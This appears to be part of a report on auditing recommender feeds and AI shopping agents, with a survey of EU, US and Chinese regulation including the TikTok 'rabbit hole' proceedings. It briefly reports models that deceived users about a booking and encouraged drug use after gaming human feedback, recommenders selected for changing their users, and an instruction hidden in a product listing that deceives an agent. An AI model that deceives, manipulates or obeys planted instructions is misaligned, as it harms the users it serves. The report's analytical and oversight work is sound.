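Audits of the same product can produce very different results. On YouTube Shorts, *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports that longer viewing kept the recommendations on a geopolitical topic, while *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports that recommendations moved away from political topics right after the first one. Some precautions take little effort. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that earlier tests could not affect later ones. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checked that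 TikTok had picked up each account's political leaning before measuring the comments shown to that account.

### Methods that include real people

#### Donated records

Users can request their own data from a platform and give it to researchers. These records capture real habits, including ones no researcher would think to script. They can show that a person's feed and clicks narrowed together, but not which change caused the other. If the records contain only what the person watched, as in the browsing data that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used, they also omit most of what the platform showed them. Repeated surveys could reveal that a person's taste changed, but they wouldn't identify the cause either.

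#### Browser extensions

An extension can change a real person's feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how:

1. The extension intercepts the posts on their way to the browser.
2. A model scores them, for instance for hostility.
3. The extension moves, removes, edits or adds posts before the page appears.
4. It records what the person saw and can place survey questions in the feed.

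The extension can move posts down fairly easily, but moving them up is harder because it receives only the posts the platform has already selected. Researchers can get more posts by loading more of the feed in the background, collecting them from a list of accounts, or copying them from other participants' feeds.

This method can test whether exposure changes what people think, as the experiments on hostile posts did. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest that an extension could also engage with extreme videos in the background to see how the recommendations change. Testing both effects on the same people with the same measure of extremity would come closer to testing the whole loop, but it would mean deliberately making someone's feed more extreme. Extensions can't show what happens when everyone's feed changes at once.

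#### Long-running platform tests

A platform can leave a random group of users on an older or simpler ranking for a year while everyone else gets the usual one. This could reveal slow changes that most tests end too early to detect. However, a difference in clicks at the end would not show that preferences had shifted, because the two groups would have been choosing from different videos. To check for a shift, the platform could show both groups the same random sample of videos for a week. If the groups still responded differently, and equally few people had left each one, their tastes had probably diverged.

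As with tests of exploration, the effects of one ranking can spill over to the other group unless the two groups' data are kept separate. Morosini and colleagues consider experiments run by platforms the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but these experiments are rare, and the platform decides whether to run them.

#### Simulation

A researcher can give the same user two different feeds and compare the results exactly only in a simulation. Simulations are also useful for testing an audit before using it. If a researcher builds in a preference shift and the audit misses it, the audit will probably miss a similar shift on a real platform. However, a simulation can't show that real people change the way simulated users do.

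### Auditing an assistant

With an assistant, an auditor can often change what the system remembers directly. To audit the jacket agent, we could write two shopping histories that differ only in colour, one full of black clothes and one with mixed colours. We would then make the same request with each history, with the agent's memory switched on and off, 50 times in each case. Suppose these are the percentages of suggested jackets that are black:

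| | Black history | Mixed history |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 75% | 35% |
| Memory off | 37% | 35% |

The effect of memory is (75 − 35) − (37 − 35) = 38 points. The audit needs repeated runs because the agent's answers vary. Even with memory off, the agent would suggest three black jackets in about one run in 20 if each suggestion were independent.

The runs also provide estimates of each jacket's propensity, its chance of appearing. A yellow jacket that appears in 12 of 50 runs has an estimated propensity of 0.24. A jacket that appears in none of the 50 runs could still have a propensity of up to about 0.06, so it isn't necessarily a blind spot.

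The auditor should log every search the agent makes and every listing it drops. If the agent searched for "black waterproof jacket", the search excluded most jackets in other colours. If it found all 200 jackets and then removed the coloured ones, the preference took effect after the search. The three suggestions would look the same in both cases, but the fix would be different.

An audit of a shopping agent should put the listings in a new random order on each run. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position strongly affects what shopping agents choose, and that the effect differs between models. Because upgrades can change an agent's behaviour, the paper proposes public dashboards that show the biases of each release.

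Several studies have tried parts of this design. *APeB* (2026) kept the request and the products the same in each of 500 shopping sessions and gave models either no history, another person's history of the same length, or the user's own. The models predicted what the user bought hardly better with another person's history than with none, but substantially better with the user's own. The benefit therefore came from the history being the user's own, not from the extra text.

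Comparing a system's performance with memory on and off can miss errors in the memory itself. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) found that, on one dataset, models predicted ratings better with a stored memory than with no history, but worse than with the full history the memory was derived from. An auditor who tested only with memory on and off would have seen the improvement but not the shortfall.

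An auditor with access to a model's probabilities can also measure how much a particular answer depends on one part of the user's history. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) keeps the agent's written reasoning fixed, removes the user's history on other platforms, and calculates how much less likely the same reasoning becomes. A large drop in probability shows that the agent relied on that history, but not whether it should have.

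The closest published audit of assistants in everyday use is *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025). The researchers paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts, nine of which asked for recommendations, into their own accounts. They then sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers without a user history but only 35% of answers from real accounts.

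Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but memory may not explain all of it, because a chat product also has hidden instructions and tools that a bare model lacks. The researchers could have separated these causes by asking each participant to repeat the prompts with memory switched off. When they simulated users by giving the model a short user profile, its answers varied even more than those from real accounts. Simulated answers can vary as much as real ones and still be wrong, so the profiles would need checking against what real users receive.

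None of these studies follows an assistant over many rounds as its own suggestions enter its memory. To test for a data loop, an auditor could have a simulated customer buy one of the assistant's three suggestions at random in each round. These purchases would contain no information about taste, so if the share of black items suggested rose more over 20 rounds than it did with memory off, the loop would be the likely cause. The customer could then say that she no longer wants black, and the auditor could count how many requests it takes for the suggestions to match those of an agent with no memory. The auditor could also read the stored notes after each round, because *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT records, found that the system had much more control than its users over what went into memory.

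## What the law requires, and what has been proposed

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) explicitly regulates recommender systems. In the text published by the Council of the EU, some duties apply to online platforms in general, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that spread what their users post or sell. Stricter duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the stricter duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

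These rules generally don't cover a shop that recommends only its own stock or a film service that licenses everything it shows. Either can still create a data loop or a preference loop.

### Disclosure of ranking criteria

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

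The video app in the earlier examples could probably comply by writing that it ranks videos mainly by how likely a user is to finish and share them. It would not have to disclose that it weights a share three times as heavily as a finish, or how many future turns it considers. Two apps with discount factors of 0 and 0.9 could publish the same description, although only the second has an incentive to change its users.

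More detail would not necessarily help. The law firm Freshfields notes that technical documentation of machine-learning systems is often hard to understand on its own, because the systems are complex and keep changing.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require companies to tell users the basic principles and purpose of their systems. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, so the state learns more than users do. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, and a government that can inspect rankings for addictive design can also use those rankings for political control.

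#### Reward reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a fuller kind of disclosure in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A reward report records what a learning system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, and what they monitor after release. The designers update it whenever the system changes. An invented report for the video app might include these entries:

| Entry | Content |
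|---|---|
| Reward | Chance of finishing a video, plus three times the chance of sharing it |
| Turns counted | One |
| Known weakness | People finish videos they wish they had skipped |
| Monitored weekly | Share of each user's feed that comes from one category |
| Change on 3 March | Reward now includes finishes of the next five videos |
| Review needed if | One category passes 60% of the feed for more than 5% of users |

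An auditor would learn from the March entry that the app had stopped being myopic. Article 27 does not clearly require a platform to announce such a change.

The main objection is that creators will game the system by begging for shares if they know that a share counts three times as much as a finish. A company could give the exact figures to regulators and a summary to the public, but it would still be describing its own system. Even an accurate report could miss an incentive. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, selection among myopic models favoured those that changed their users, so a useful report would have to include how the company decides which models to keep.

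### The user's choice of feed

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one version that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. If a platform offers several versions, Article 27 requires it to let people switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the page where the ranking appears.

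The unprofiled version does not have to show the newest posts first. A platform could show everyone its most-watched videos, which would stop recommendations from adapting to each user but could increase popularity bias.

Platforms can also make it tedious to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, in preliminary proceedings, to preserve users' choice of feed.

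Switching to another feed does not undo the effects of the first. When Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm for users, the users' opinions did not measurably change, possibly because they still followed accounts the algorithm had shown them. China's rules go further in one respect, since users can not only turn off personalisation but also delete the labels a service has attached to them, which directly corrects the service's record of them.

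#### Feeds from third parties

Some researchers want platforms to let outsiders rank posts. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed this in 2020 and called it "middleware". The platform would supply the posts, a company or charity of the user's choice would rank them, and the platform would display them in that order. The woman whose video app never played the repair lesson could subscribe to a cycling club's feed. The social network Bluesky already offers feeds built by other people, and the browser extension tested by Stray and colleagues reranked feeds on three large platforms for six months without the platforms' help.

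Privacy is the most serious difficulty. To rank posts from a user's friends, the outsider has to process those posts, and the friends never agreed to that. Running the ranking program on the user's device would keep the posts there, but few people would want to inspect what the program does. An outsider paid through advertising would also have the same reason as the platform to maximise watch time.

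### Repeated exposure and the TikTok case

Article 34 requires very large services to assess the risks that their design creates, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The services must consider how their recommenders influence each risk. Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include changing the recommender.

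Neither article mentions changes in what people want. A company would have to assess whether its feed made users anxious, but if the feed only made them love stunt videos, the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

The Commission's proceedings against TikTok are the main test of these duties. The Commission opened the proceedings on 19 February 2024, according to a Commission text reprinted by IT-Online, and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

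The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

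The second, on 24 July, concerned minors' accounts. Children can make their accounts public, and TikTok's For You feed can then recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone. The European Commission wants TikTok to make minors' accounts visible by default only to people the child has accepted, and to stop recommending minors' posts to other users.

The third set, announced on 6 November, concerns the data loop. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes TikTok breached Article 34 by failing to assess this risk adequately and Article 35 by failing to reduce it effectively.

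Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They argue that such videos look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. They also say that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Giving up viewing time would be a large change for a video feed.

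TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok can now read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. The Commission could fine TikTok only after a final decision.

#### What would prove or refute the charge

The charge that TikTok assessed its risks poorly depends mostly on documents. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk report. In it, TikTok admits that recommendations may narrow what people see and that repeated viewing may harm well-being. But it gives one rating to the broad category "Online Engagement Risks" and provides little information on how often similar videos follow one another or whether they become more extreme. TikTok could answer the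 charge by producing internal studies that had measured both before the Commission asked.

The charge that the measures are ineffective depends on their outcomes. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which break up runs of similar videos. Isola points out that TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk partly with figures on the removal of rule-breaking videos. Those figures don't measure whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows.

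The best evidence would be a randomised comparison of feeds with and without the safeguard, reported separately for the people who see the most of this content. Suppose that without the safeguard, 990 of 1,000 teenagers see two sad videos per hundred and the other ten see 60. With it, the 990 see one and the ten see 58. The average falls by 39%, from 2.58 to 1.57, but the ten who needed the safeguard see almost as many sad videos as before.

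Each side can cite published audits. Kaplan and colleagues found that the "Not Interested" button worked for cooking videos, but in some runs the topic returned when the account watched such videos again. That fits the Commission's complaint about viewing time. The tests covered only cooking, fitness and betting, though, and a platform may treat sad videos differently.

It is harder to determine whether the feed makes people ill. The Commission may not legally need to, since Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects on public health and minors as well as actual ones. Testing it scientifically would require surveys of well-being in randomly assigned groups, and the results could be surprising. For example, hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression in the trial by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues.

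Officials told reporters they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, but were keeping their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how many users fall into rabbit holes, or how deep they go.

### Feeds for minors

The Commission has also proposed a law for children, the KIDS Act, published in September 2026. EU guidelines from 2025 already recommend safer feeds for minors, but they are not binding (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). The Act would make some of these recommendations compulsory. It would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Platforms also could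 not rely solely on engagement to choose what children see (Martin). A platform might satisfy that rule by adding one signal with little weight to a ranker that still runs mostly on watch time, so much would depend on how regulators interpret "solely".

In the United States, states have acted first. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds", which they define broadly as feeds that recommend users' posts based on data about the viewer. Platforms may not show such feeds to minors without a parent's consent, but can still show posts from accounts the minor follows. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

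The main legal objection to regulating feeds is that it restricts free expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's limits on feeds, partly because whether a feed is protected depends on how the platform's algorithm works, but it blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. Both rulings came early in litigation, so later decisions could differ.

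The more closely a recommender follows engagement, the weaker the platform's claim that its feed expresses anything. But a platform that calls the feed its own speech may become liable for it. In 2024 another federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over a child's death to proceed. The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so the usual immunity for other people's posts did not cover them.

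China's 2022 rules forbid algorithms that induce addiction in users of any age. In a campaign that began in November 2024, the government also told platforms to stop pushing highly similar content to users. Fines under the 2022 rules are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but regulators can also suspend a service's updates.

### Manipulation and steering

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies to recommenders and assistants alike, but only if a case meets all of these conditions:

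1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The stunt feed described earlier would probably be allowed, because it changed what a woman enjoys without deceiving her about anything in particular, and loving stunt videos is hardly a significant harm. One of the models trained by Williams and colleagues lied about a booking, which is deceptive and could change a user's plans, but a missed trip may not be harmful enough. Another encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs, and a released product that did this could well meet all four conditions.

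In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission recognises that a system can pick up manipulative techniques during training, for instance by gaming human feedback. This suggests that the word "purposefully" doesn't excuse a company whose system learned such behaviour by itself. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not a deceptive technique.

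#### Consumer law

The DSA has a lower threshold. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, with no mention of harm. But it applies only to online platforms, and it exempts practices that consumer and data-protection law already covers.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of turnover in some cross-border cases. It would also let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but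 the proposed article on advertising omits it.

#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits steering for a different reason, to protect competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", the largest platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses its title phrase for such a platform's ability to steer users' choices while deciding which businesses they see. It lists 15 objectives that could pull a recommender away from independent advice, including retaining users, learning their preferences and promoting the platform's own products.

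Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from rivals, and Article 13 forbids them from getting around their duties, including through design. The Act does not regulate recommendation power as such. A gatekeeper that trained its users to want whatever was most profitable could comply with Article 6(5) if it treated rivals' similar products equally.

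### Outside access to evidence

Article 37 requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the company met its legal duties, so a positive opinion is not evidence that a feed left its users unchanged. Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment and the audit report, but lets it remove confidential information.

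Under Article 40, researchers can ask for anything publicly accessible on the service, or apply for "vetted" status and request internal data to study systemic risks. Studying exposure usually requires vetted status, because public data, such as a video's like count, doesn't show who saw the video and scrolled past.

SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* mentions preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

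#### Long-term control groups

A law could require large platforms to run the year-long tests described earlier, in which a small random group of users gets a simpler ranking, and to publish how the results differ between groups. The DSA mentions testing recommenders as a possible safeguard but does not require this.

One argument against such groups comes from a Bloomberg report that Martin recounts, about an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16, in February 2022. The app had been showing him many videos about sadness and suicide.

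A mandatory scheme could give everyone the known safety features and vary only how strongly the feed pursues engagement. It could also exclude minors and stop early if people were getting worse. But excluding minors would leave the effects on them unmeasured, and it isn't always clear in advance which feature is the safe one. Platforms could also lose a lot of viewing time, judging by the 35% fall when the Indian platform Kalra studied switched people to random posts.

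### Which rules reach assistants

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the stricter DSA duties will apply to it from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, since many conversations don't involve a web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled.

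| Rule | Status | Reach to assistants |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, ranking criteria | In force | Unclear, because Article 27 names online platforms |
| DSA, risk assessment and mitigation | In force | ChatGPT's search from January 2027, chat unsettled |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | In force | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Markets Act | In force | Only services of designated gatekeepers |
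| New York and California feed laws | Passed | Generally no |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | AI companions and general chatbots used by minors |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Traders' interfaces, AI agents unsettled |

The Digital Markets Act covers search engines and "virtual assistants", which are software that takes a request and gives access to other services. It does not list generative AI, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, but an agent that books hotel rooms could count as a virtual assistant. The Commission would still have to designate the agent's maker as a gatekeeper.

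Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether that proposal would protect people who use AI agents. One difficulty is that it bans interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, but an instruction hidden in a product listing deceives the agent, and the customer never sees it. A court might decide that this still distorts the customer's behaviour, but the summary of the ban does not settle the question.

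#### Decision traces

If the woman who bought the black jacket through her shopping agent lives in the EU, the agent's notes about her are personal data, so she can already ask for a copy and have errors corrected. But these rights would not normally give her a list of the 197 jackets the agent rejected.

A decision trace would record the shopper's request, the notes the agent used, its searches, the listings it found and dropped, and any payment from a seller. The AI Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it does not class ordinary shopping agents as high-risk. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social networks to the high-risk category, but the final law left them out.

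A trace should record actions more than explanations, since a language model's stated reasons for a choice may not be what determined it. The strongest objection to keeping traces is privacy, because a full record of what someone asked an agent to find could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a partner. Storing the trace on the user's device and deleting it after a few months would reduce that risk, but an auditor looking for bias across thousands of customers would then need each of them to hand over their records.
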